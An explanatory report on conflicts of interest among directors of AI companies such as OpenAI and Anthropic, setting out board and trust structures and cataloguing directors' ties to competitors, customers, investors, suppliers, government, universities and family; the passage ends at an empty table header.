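# Conflicts of interest among part-time directors of AI companies, and what full-time board service changes

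## What a director of an AI company does, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A board of directors is the group of people with final authority over a company. The board chooses the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. It also questions the chief executive at meetings through the year, approves the largest decisions, and checks that the company obeys the law and keeps to its purpose. Most directors who are not executives serve part-time and have another job. The boards of the leading AI companies include the chief executives of two banks and a drug maker, a partner in a venture capital firm, and a university professor. Such a job can give a director reasons to care about something besides the company's good, and it takes up time. One proposed remedy is to make the board seat a full-time job for someone who works for nobody else. Whether that would help depends on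 what directors decide, whom the law obliges them to serve, and who chooses them.

### What the board decides

In American companies, shareholders usually elect the board, which oversees the company. The board's strongest power is to hire and remove the chief executive. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and staff with a large share in a company's future profits, who can push it towards profit whatever its charter requires. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not sustain the decision against people the company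 depended on. A fully independent board would have faced the same pressure.

Boards also approve takeovers, share issues and contracts large enough to shape the company. The sums are unusually large in AI. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A director's second employer is most likely to matter in these decisions, because it may be the other party to the deal.

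Directors also oversee safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole organisation develops and releases models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee effectively has a right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Safety decisions can cost a company money, and NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

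### The duty of loyalty, and three kinds of conflict

The duty of loyalty is a director's legal duty to put the organisation's interests before their own or anyone else's. A director may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company, pass its confidential plans to another employer, or vote for a deal because it benefits that employer. The classic American case is *Guth v. Loft*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1939. Charles Guth, president of a company that made sweets and ran soda fountains, bought into Pepsi-Cola for himself while using his company's money and staff. The court made him hand over the shares. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide.

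At an AI company, it is less obvious whose interests count as the organisation's. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of such a company may weigh the stockholders' financial return, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. So a director who votes to hold back a profitable model out of concern for the public is not being disloyal. But this freedom also makes disloyalty harder to spot, because a director whose other employer would gain from the delay can give the same reasons.

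An outside tie is any job, board seat, investment, funding source or personal relationship that gives a director an interest beyond the company. For example, a director of an AI company who also runs a group of hospitals has an outside tie. Whether a tie is a conflict of interest depends on the decision at hand.

- She has an **actual** conflict when the board votes on a contract to supply those hospitals, because she now has a duty to each side of the bargain.
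- The conflict is **potential** while no contract is in view but the hospitals may well want one.
- It is merely **apparent** when she has no stake in the decision but a reasonable outsider would suspect one, say because the buyer is a hospital group that she left last year and in which she holds nothing.

None of these conflicts implies misconduct. They arise from a director's position, and an honest director can have several. A director with an actual conflict usually recuses themselves, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote on that matter. A potential conflict calls for disclosure and monitoring. An explanation may be enough for an apparent conflict, although some boards prefer that the director recuse themselves anyway.

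A shortage of time is a separate problem from a conflict of interest, though the two very often have the same cause. The hospital executive may be scrupulous about every contract and still arrive at meetings without having read the papers. Recusal doesn't fix that, and if anything makes it worse, since a director who leaves the room for part of the agenda oversees less of the company. Conversely, a retired investor may have plenty of time but a serious conflict because of a large holding in a rival.

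### Part-time, non-employee, independent, full-time

These four words describe different things, but companies and newspapers often use them interchangeably. "Part-time" refers to a director's hours, while "non-employee" means that the director is not on the company's staff, whatever other ties he or she has to it. Sam Altman at OpenAI and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic are employees of the companies they help to oversee. Yasmin Razavi is a non-employee director of Anthropic, but she has a large outside tie to the company as a partner at Spark Capital, which has invested in it.

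An independent director is a non-employee director whom the board has found, under a stated rule, to have no ties that would impair their judgement. The same person can be independent under one rule but not another, and a director can qualify as independent while having a demanding job elsewhere and some dealings with the company.

A full-time non-employee director works full-time on the board seat, has no other job, and is neither a member of management nor subordinate to it. The term is easy to misread because at most companies the only directors who work there full-time are executives. A retired person who attends a handful of meetings a year is not a full-time director in this sense, because the seat takes up only part of a working week. As of December 2026, no leading AI company was known to have a full-time non-employee director.

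### OpenAI: two boards, mostly the same people

OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC, each with its own board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time. *Not For Private Gain* adds that only the Foundation can appoint these directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. The Foundation has no shareholders to elect its own board, so the sitting directors choose new ones, as is usual in such nonprofits.

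In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. OpenAI describes all but Altman as independent. In July the company named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Vince was to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. The Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with experience at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors.

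Nine of the eleven also vote on the Group board. The exceptions are Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano, who has joined it. Both attend Group meetings as nonvoting observers. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, it promised that a second Foundation director would give up any vote at the Group within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to fulfil that promise, although OpenAI had said a Foundation director would "transition" and he is a newcomer.

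OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. But when the Foundation has to restrain the Group, most of the people responsible for doing so are reviewing their own decisions. Fortune (2026) reports the argument of Harvard's Jesse Fried that the directors are no more constrained now than in 2023. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he worries about their successors, since a governance arrangement has to work for decades. The same article reports that Altman selected the current board, but this does not fit at least one member, D'Angelo, who was on the board that dismissed Altman. Inside Philanthropy identifies D'Angelo as the only director from that episode who still has a seat. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

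The committee belongs to the Foundation, but its remit also covers the Group's models. Not For Private Gain stresses that the committee's duty is to the mission alone, and that directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. But the Foundation itself has a large financial stake in the Group. When the restructuring closed, it held 26% of the Group, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Directors do not personally receive this money, so it is not a personal outside tie. However, a director who delays a release reduces, at least for a while, what the Foundation can give away.

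### Anthropic: one board and a trust that elects most of it

Anthropic has a single board with seven seats. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors to four of them. Anthropic set up the Trust to be financially disinterested, so its trustees hold no shares in the company. The trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust holds one special share, called Class T, which lets it vote for directors but gives it no claim on profits.

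A different special share, called Class F, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three board seats. The seven co-founders hold it through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, and can never outvote the founders. Class E shares, for other employees, and Class N shares, mainly for strategic business partners, carry little or no voting power.

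Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders elected Razavi, and the Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust's fourth seat has been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026; loops presumes his resignation had to do with a conflict of interest. *Anthropic IPO*, a November profile of Narasimhan in Financial Express, lists the same six directors, and no report of a seventh had appeared by December. Razavi remained the only outside investor on the board after the listing, according to HotNews.ro's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi*, but the founders' votes now decide whether she keeps her seat.

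The vacancy leaves the Trust without the board majority that descriptions of Anthropic usually give it. The Trust has four of the seven seats, but with one empty, the sitting directors are split three and three. Under the company charter that loops described in October, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote. If the listing left that rule in place, Dario Amodei and the two directors whom the Trust did not choose can carry a contested vote until the Trust fills its seat.

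The Trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit points out. It would have to elect or replace directors who would then dismiss him. It receives advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October, loops complained that the trust agreement, which might let shareholders dissolve the Trust, was still not public.

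Anthropic's listing documents also show how much work falls to the Trust's three directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, names Hastings as lead independent director and Narasimhan and Liddell as the only members of the safety and risk committee. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, also chairs the committee on executive pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Because the Trust controls the board majority, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

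The Trust also has a vacancy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that four of its five seats were filled in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the fifth in August to become an Anthropic executive.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Members, as far as public reports show in December 2026 | Known vacancies |
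|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Its own directors | Taylor, Altman, Christiano, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez, Vince | None |
| OpenAI Group board | The Foundation | The same, except that Kolter and Christiano observe without a vote | None |
| Anthropic board | The Trust (four seats); shareholders, with a founder majority (three seats) | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan; Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi | One Trust seat |
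| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | One |

Google, Meta and xAI have nothing comparable above their boards. Google answers to the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Shareholders elect every director at Alphabet and Meta, but the founders hold shares with extra votes. These shares give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin a joint majority at Alphabet. xAI is part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. The directors of all three also oversee large businesses other than AI models, such as advertising or rockets, so AI safety competes with more topics for a place on the agenda.

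### Why AI companies are a hard case

It is much harder for an AI company than for an aircraft engine maker to find directors with no connection to its product, because nearly any large employer may use AI. More than half of the Fortune 500 had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the preceding twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A randomly chosen Fortune 500 chief executive is therefore more likely than not to run a customer of that size.

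Most of these ties are too small to sway anyone. A hundred thousand dollars is negligible to a Fortune 500 company, and a rule that treated every such customer as a conflict would disqualify people needlessly. But about 250 customers had each brought in $10 million or more, and the five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which is over $8 billion based on The Tech Portal's figure of $33.24 billion for those months. A director who worked for one of those five would be in a very different position from one whose firm pays for a few hundred subscriptions.

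Suppliers and investors overlap as well. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the listing. Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and competes with it through its Gemini models. A Google executive on Anthropic's board would read the same board papers as a supplier, an owner and a competitor.

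These relationships also change without the director doing anything. A drug company can be an AI developer's customer one year and its competitor in some part of drug discovery the next. When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, Anthropic presented health care and the life sciences as areas where AI could do the most good. That month it also bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million in stock, and has since been hiring biologists and chemists.

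The last difficulty is that people who understand advanced AI well enough to question its developers have usually worked for one of them, taken research money from one, or depend on one's products. Stubbs has an ordinary tie of this kind. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he was an adviser on AI at Harvard until about three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, and that he helped secure access there to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. He still sits on a faculty committee on generative AI, and he now helps choose most of the board of Anthropic, one of the university's suppliers. By the definitions above, this is a potential conflict, and probably a mild one. A company that turned away everyone in his position would have to choose mainly among retired people and specialists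 in fields far from AI.

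## Listing a director's outside ties: the main kinds, with cases

Someone judging a director needs to know the director's outside ties, which decisions each one affects, and which way it would push a director who gave in to it. For example, a director who runs a competing chatbot business has a reason to want the company's next chatbot delayed. A director whose bank buys the company's models has a reason to want them early and cheap. Most ties at AI companies are to competitors, customers, investors and suppliers, governments, universities and research groups, or family. Many directors have several ties, and one firm can be both a customer and a competitor.

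Official filings don't list all of a director's outside ties. American listed companies must disclose significant dealings with a firm in which a director is involved, but they don't have to disclose that the firm competes with them (Meyer, 2023, *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*). Meta's proxy statement for 2023, the document it sends shareholders before they vote, covered two investments by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of its director Marc Andreessen. One was in Coinbase, which bought advertising from Meta, and the other was in Within, which Meta bought. Meta told shareholders that neither interfered with his independent judgement. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, which competed with Meta's AI work, but Meta didn't have to mention those investments. Anyone compiling a list therefore also has to check customer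 case studies, investors' portfolios and the director's announcements.

An outside tie shows that a director had a reason to bias a decision. Showing that the director did so takes evidence about the decision itself, such as minutes, testimony or a vote that is hard to explain otherwise. The public has almost none of this evidence for the cases below.

### Competitors

Nearly everything a board discusses would interest a rival, including unreleased models, prices, hiring plans and possible takeovers. A director with a tie to a competitor might vote to hold the company back. Even without voting, he might pass what he learns to the other firm, perhaps unintentionally.

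Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said he wanted to invest in companies that use OpenAI's technology, Meyer reports. As a director, he would have had a say over the prices and access rules those companies depended on. In the same announcement, he mentioned Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded the year before and Greylock had incubated. Inflection was building language models to compete with OpenAI's and had a personal assistant called Pi. Hoffman's tie to a direct competitor looks like a more serious problem than the investments in OpenAI's customers that he gave as his reason for leaving.

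Hoffman kept his seat on the board of Microsoft, whose Copilot assistants also competed with Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay the start-up about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, so he had ties to both sides of the deal. Resigning from one board can therefore leave the same conflict in place on another, though his ties do not show that he influenced the terms.

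Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board. He is chief executive of Quora, which owns Poe, an app that offers chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Quora is therefore a customer of OpenAI, a distributor for its rivals, and a competitor for ChatGPT's users. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, has a similar mix of ties to OpenAI through Sierra, the AI start-up he runs.

D'Angelo's tie attracted attention because of the timing of Sam Altman's dismissal. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced that users would be able to build custom versions of ChatGPT and offer them in a store. Poe already let people build bots and earn money from them. Eleven days later D'Angelo and other board members voted to dismiss Altman, and some commentators suspected a connection.

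There is little evidence linking Poe to Altman's dismissal. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, collect the explanations given at the time. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and one source described a split between directors who favoured commercial growth and directors who favoured the nonprofit mission. Neither explanation involves Poe. Three other directors, none with a known interest in Quora, also voted to dismiss him. Altman defended D'Angelo at the end of that month. According to Meyer, he wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave the board if it ever thought that necessary. Altman's defence has some weight because he had more reason than anyone to complain. But he had also just returned to a company where D'Angelo was still a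 director, so he had a reason to make peace.

D'Angelo now sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and it is difficult to say which way his job at Quora would push him there. A delay to ChatGPT might send some users to Quora's Poe, but a delay to a model that Poe resells would make Poe worse. When a tie pushes in both directions, an outsider can't infer much from how the director votes.

Directors who are investors often have ties to competitors through the other companies they fund. In 2023, John Doerr was both a director of Alphabet, Google's parent, and chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Kleiner Perkins was an investor in Together AI, which competed with Google's cloud business. Doerr had stepped back from new investments more than seven years earlier. When Meyer raised this with Charles Elson, a scholar of corporate governance at the University of Delaware, Elson replied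 that Kleiner Perkins still paid Doerr and that Doerr still owed it a duty. Elson thought a director with a tie to a competitor should give up one of the two roles, and he considered the case for this stronger the more the two firms compete. Fortune asked Hoffman, Andreessen, Doerr and their companies for comment, but none of them provided one.

David Berger, a lawyer who advises Silicon Valley companies, made the case to Meyer for tolerating such ties. Companies often invite these directors because they want people who know what is going on in the industry, and he thinks the spread of knowledge between firms has created a great deal of value in California. A director who knows no other AI company may be a poor judge of this one. Berger accepts that the conflict is real and offers this knowledge as a benefit to weigh against it. He also warned that when a small group of people sit on one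 another's boards, the dangers include monopoly and losing touch with the outside world.

### Customers

A director who works for a customer has a reason to favour lower prices, early access to new models, generous usage limits and product plans that suit their industry. They may also not want the company to offer the same terms to their employer's rivals. On safety, a customer usually gains from a quick release.

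Two OpenAI directors run banks that are OpenAI customers. David Vélez is chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince is chief executive of BNY, a custody bank, which holds and administers investments for its clients. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that both banks are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and that this may create conflicts of interest. The profiles reveal little about the size of the contracts. If each bank pays OpenAI a sum that is minor for both sides, the tie is weak. But if a bank has rebuilt its customer service or back office around OpenAI's models, its chief executive needs those models to stay cheap and available, regardless of the contract's size.

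OpenAI presented the appointments as a gain in experience. Taylor said, according to Dina, that the two men had used technology to reshape financial services and that their background would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". This is a reasonable argument for having a large customer's view on the board, but the statement, as Dina quotes it, doesn't mention the banks' contracts or what happens when the board discusses what large customers should pay.

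A bank is an unusual customer in safety decisions because it wants good models but is also an obvious target for criminals who might use a model to break into computer systems. OpenAI has classed its Astra model as having critical capabilities in cyber operations, according to Not For Private Gain. A bank's chief executive might want a model like that released to the bank's own security staff and withheld from almost everyone else. Vélez and Vince vote on the Group board, so they could have this interest in a decision about who gets access. A smaller concern is that Vince chairs the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. These include revenue from his own bank, although that revenue is presumably a very small part of the total.

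Anthropic's closest equivalent is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. It is not publicly established whether Novartis is an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic did not call it one when announcing his appointment. A careful list should record this as a potential customer tie for now.

Narasimhan's job at Novartis can create a conflict even without a contract between Novartis and Anthropic. BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma* notes that Anthropic has partnerships with Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie. All three compete with Novartis, so detailed board papers on those partnerships could give Narasimhan information about how his rivals use AI in their research. He also remains on the board of the American drug industry's trade association, which he used to chair, so he has an interest in the industry's shared positions as well as in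 his own company.

Financial Express reports that Anthropic, which bought a biology start-up in April, has also launched a product called Claude Science and set up a molecular biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Novartis gains from this work as long as it stays a service for drug companies, but may face a new competitor if Anthropic starts to develop its own drugs. Novartis's chief executive would then have a reason to steer Anthropic back towards selling tools. In the next few years, Anthropic's board will probably have to choose between selling tools and developing drugs.

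Safety policy can also create a conflict. AI developers restrict what their models will do in biology because they fear helping someone make a weapon, but those restrictions sometimes get in the way of legitimate drug research, so a drug company would usually prefer looser ones. Narasimhan's job at Novartis therefore gives him a conflict on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, which has only two members and would normally handle such questions. The same job also gave him relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and few people know more about proving to a regulator that a product is safe enough to sell.

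### Investors and suppliers

Investors usually sit on a young company's board because they have invested in it. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms insist on seats to reduce the risk of investing in start-ups, and that the seats let them influence the choice of senior managers, the budget and the decision to sell the company. A director from a venture firm owes a duty of loyalty to the company and another duty to the people whose money the firm manages.

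Yasmin Razavi has this ordinary kind of tie. *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership (Palazzolo, 2026), lists her under Spark Capital, which led a $450 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2023. Spark and Anthropic both want Anthropic to prosper, so her duties to them agree on most votes. They diverge when Anthropic considers giving up profit for safety, or when timing matters. A venture fund usually has to return money to its investors after about ten years, so it may prefer a high share price in a particular year to a more valuable company much later.

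Venture investors have another conflict before a company goes public. They usually hold preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack, so a sale or a funding round can be good for one class and bad for the other. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares when the company goes public, which removes this part of the conflict. But the fund can then sell its shares on the market, so it has a new temptation to favour whatever raises the price just before it sells.

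Anthropic uses its corporate structure to limit investor influence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now elect most of the board, though its appointees did not form a majority until Narasimhan joined in April 2026, as Anthropic said at the time. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no vote except where the law requires one, so a partner that holds only this stock cannot vote for directors.

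The trustees hold no Anthropic shares, but Narasimhan, one of the directors they chose, has a stake. Bodhi LLC, a company he and his wife own, bought preferred shares for $9,999,614, Financial Express reports, citing the prospectus. These correspond to 169,770 ordinary shares, worth about $18.9 million when trading opened at $111.50. Owning shares gives a director a reason to care how the company performs, which is why many companies encourage it. At a public benefit corporation, it also gives the director a personal reason to favor profit when it conflicts with the public benefit. Narasimhan's stake is separate from his job at Novartis, so he would keep it if he resigned from that job.

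Suppliers want an AI company to spend, and the largest sums go to computing. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who sits on OpenAI's boards, has worked for decades in the kind of finance that pays for it. He founded Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock acquired in 2024 (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). In September 2024 the two firms formed a partnership with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to finance data centres and the power stations that supply them. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025, two months after Ogunlesi became an OpenAI director. In October 2025 the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion.

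Ogunlesi has a reason to favour large, long commitments to data centres, since they raise the value of his firm's holdings in the sector. His conflict becomes actual if OpenAI negotiates with a data centre or power company that one of the firm's funds owns. The partnership also includes xAI, a direct competitor, and Microsoft, which is OpenAI's investor, supplier and rival. OpenAI nonetheless describes Ogunlesi as independent, and he may well be under a rule based mainly on payments between OpenAI and a director's employer. He also knows how suppliers think, as few other candidates would, which is useful when OpenAI has to decide whether its computing contracts are sensible.

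Chris Liddell, a director of Anthropic, has a more distant supplier tie. When Anthropic appointed him, it disclosed that he is also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants. AI companies need a great deal of electricity, so Anthropic or one of its computing suppliers might one day buy power from Commonwealth. For now the conflict is only potential, and he needs only to disclose it.

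A company can have a tie to a board without having a director on it, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor and main supplier of computing, a seat as a nonvoting observer. An observer may hear the board's discussions and read its papers, and for a firm that also sells AI products, that information may be worth as much as a vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said that OpenAI's new board had made significant progress and that the observer role was no longer necessary. A few weeks later, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report to shareholders.

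### Government

A director who also works for a government can face a conflict in either job. At the company, the board decides what to tell officials, how to respond to their tests and what rules to lobby for. In the government job, the same person may help decide which companies to examine and how strictly. The public might worry that the official will go easy on the company, and rivals might worry about what the official has learned about them.

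Paul Christiano joined the Foundation board in September 2026 and remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce, evaluates leading AI models, including how they affect national security. Christiano also joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the release of models that CAISI might evaluate.

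According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "As a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of competitors' models. The quoted phrase ties the recusal to his government job at CAISI. The announcement contains no matching promise for his work at OpenAI. Under the published terms, he could take part when the committee discusses what to give CAISI for testing or how to respond to what CAISI finds.

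The published terms may not cover two other things. The first is CAISI's work on standards and guidance for the whole industry, which affect OpenAI as much as any other company. Whether the terms cover this work depends on how broadly "OpenAI-related" is read. The second is confidential information about rival companies' systems, which Christiano may already have because he has worked on evaluations of frontier models since CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. Recusal from future evaluations doesn't remove that knowledge, although he presumably has a duty to keep it secret.

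The recusal is still broad, and it deprives the government of Christiano's help with evaluating models, one of the things he knows best, for as long as he holds both posts.

Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as had Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, which Anthropic said was to pre-empt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. When Christiano left in April 2024, Anthropic said only that he was taking a new role as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

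In 2024 Christiano gave up the oversight of one AI company when he joined the institute, and in 2026 he took up the oversight of another while staying there. These choices may be consistent. A head of AI safety could hardly have recused himself from evaluating models, because that was central to his job, but an adviser can do so more easily. Even so, a stricter standard was possible. Matheny left because conflicts might arise with his work at an organisation that advises governments but does not regulate anyone.

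Anthropic's Trust has not applied that standard to everyone. Richard Fontaine, a current trustee, runs the Center for a New American Security, according to R&D World. Like RAND, the Center is a research organisation that publishes on AI policy, including limits on exporting advanced chips, which Anthropic has lobbied on. RAND may have had more projects related to Anthropic, but the tie is of the same kind.

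Christiano explains his decision to join the board in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), but does not discuss the government post there. He estimates the risk of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also writes that neither OpenAI nor the industry is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A belief, even a strong one, is not an outside tie, though some shareholders may call him biased. Christiano gains nothing elsewhere if OpenAI delays a model because he is worried about it, and the Foundation chose him knowing what he thought.

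A former government post is a weaker tie than a current one. Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command before he joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, and he sits on the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has since signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed it. As a retired general, Nakasone no longer answers to the Pentagon, but this is still an apparent conflict because his loyalties and friendships may lead an outsider to wonder how hard he would question a contract with it.

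### Universities and research groups

A university is a less obvious source of conflict than a bank or a rival, but it may seek grants, free computing, early access to models and jobs for its graduates from AI companies. A professor on the board therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with management, while a director who chairs a safety committee sometimes has to strain that relationship.

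Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He also sits on the board of the Foundation, which makes grants, so he may face a conflict that directors of ordinary companies usually do not. Inside Philanthropy reports that the Foundation's AI resilience programme is finalising more than $130 million in grants for subjects that include model safety and cybersecurity. Kolter's department would be a natural applicant, and he would have an actual conflict if Carnegie Mellon applied. Nakasone, who founded an institute for national defence at Vanderbilt University, could face the same conflict over grants for security research.

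Kolter's tie to a company deserves more attention than his tie to the university. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks on them. When OpenAI appointed him in August 2024, it listed him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. The following January, OpenAI reported that it had worked with Gray Swan to test whether people could break the safeguards of a new model, o3-mini. A firm like this gains when developers commission outside tests and treat attacks on models as a serious problem, and Kolter chairs the committee that reviews how OpenAI does both.

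His tie to Gray Swan would push him towards more testing, which most people would also want from the chair of a safety committee. That makes it less worrying than a tie that rewards speed, but it is still a conflict, because a chair with an interest in one testing firm has a reason to prefer that firm to its competitors and to judge its work kindly. It would therefore help to know how much of Gray Swan he still owns.

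Some evidence suggests that Kolter's ties have not kept him from standing up to management. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He also said that OpenAI had not resisted. An outsider cannot tell whether the committee should have done more without knowing which models these were and how long they were delayed.

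Christiano also has a research tie. He founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, an independent organisation that has tested models for OpenAI. If the committee has to judge how far to rely on METR's findings, one of its members will have founded the group METR came from. The tie is distant enough that disclosure is probably sufficient.

### Family and personal relationships

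Unlike the other kinds, personal ties don't appear in any contract or payroll. They matter most in decisions about people, such as appointments, pay, promotions and dismissals. They can also matter when a director's relative works for a competitor.

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. In an unusually frank disclosure published with the grant, Open Philanthropy said that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. As a director, Karnofsky therefore oversaw an organisation that he funded and whose senior researchers included his housemate and future brother-in-law.

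As a funder, Karnofsky had a reason to see that OpenAI spent the money as Open Philanthropy intended, with attention to the risks of AI. The family tie could have affected any decision about Dario Amodei's position, or about a dispute between Amodei and the rest of the management. It became far more serious when the Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with five colleagues, because Karnofsky's wife was now helping to run a direct competitor. Open Philanthropy's disclosure had let readers of the grant announcement judge the original tie, but only leaving the board could deal with this new conflict. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

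Shivon Zilis was a director of OpenAI from 2020 until March 2023. She was also an executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and had twins with Musk in November 2021. Business Insider made the births public in July 2022, citing court documents about the children's names. Musk had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018 after disagreements about its direction. Her ties to Musk could have biased her decisions about OpenAI's dealings with him and put confidential information at risk, especially once he began to plan his own AI company. He founded xAI the month she left the board.

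Zilis's case shows why a list should include personal relationships. A list based on employers and shareholdings could have included her public job at Neuralink as a link to Musk, but it would have missed their closer, private relationship. This does not show that she voted in Musk's interest or against OpenAI's.

Anthropic's board chair currently has a family tie to its chief executive. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board, according to Anthropic, and her brother Dario is chief executive. If the board ever had to consider dismissing him, its chair would be both his subordinate and his sister. A director with doubts about him would need to raise them with someone other than the chair, and Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, would be the obvious person.

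The table lists the main cases and what would happen to each tie if the director gave up the outside job. For past cases, it describes the director's situation while serving on the board.

| Tie | Decisions at risk | Would leaving the outside job end it? |
|---|---|---|
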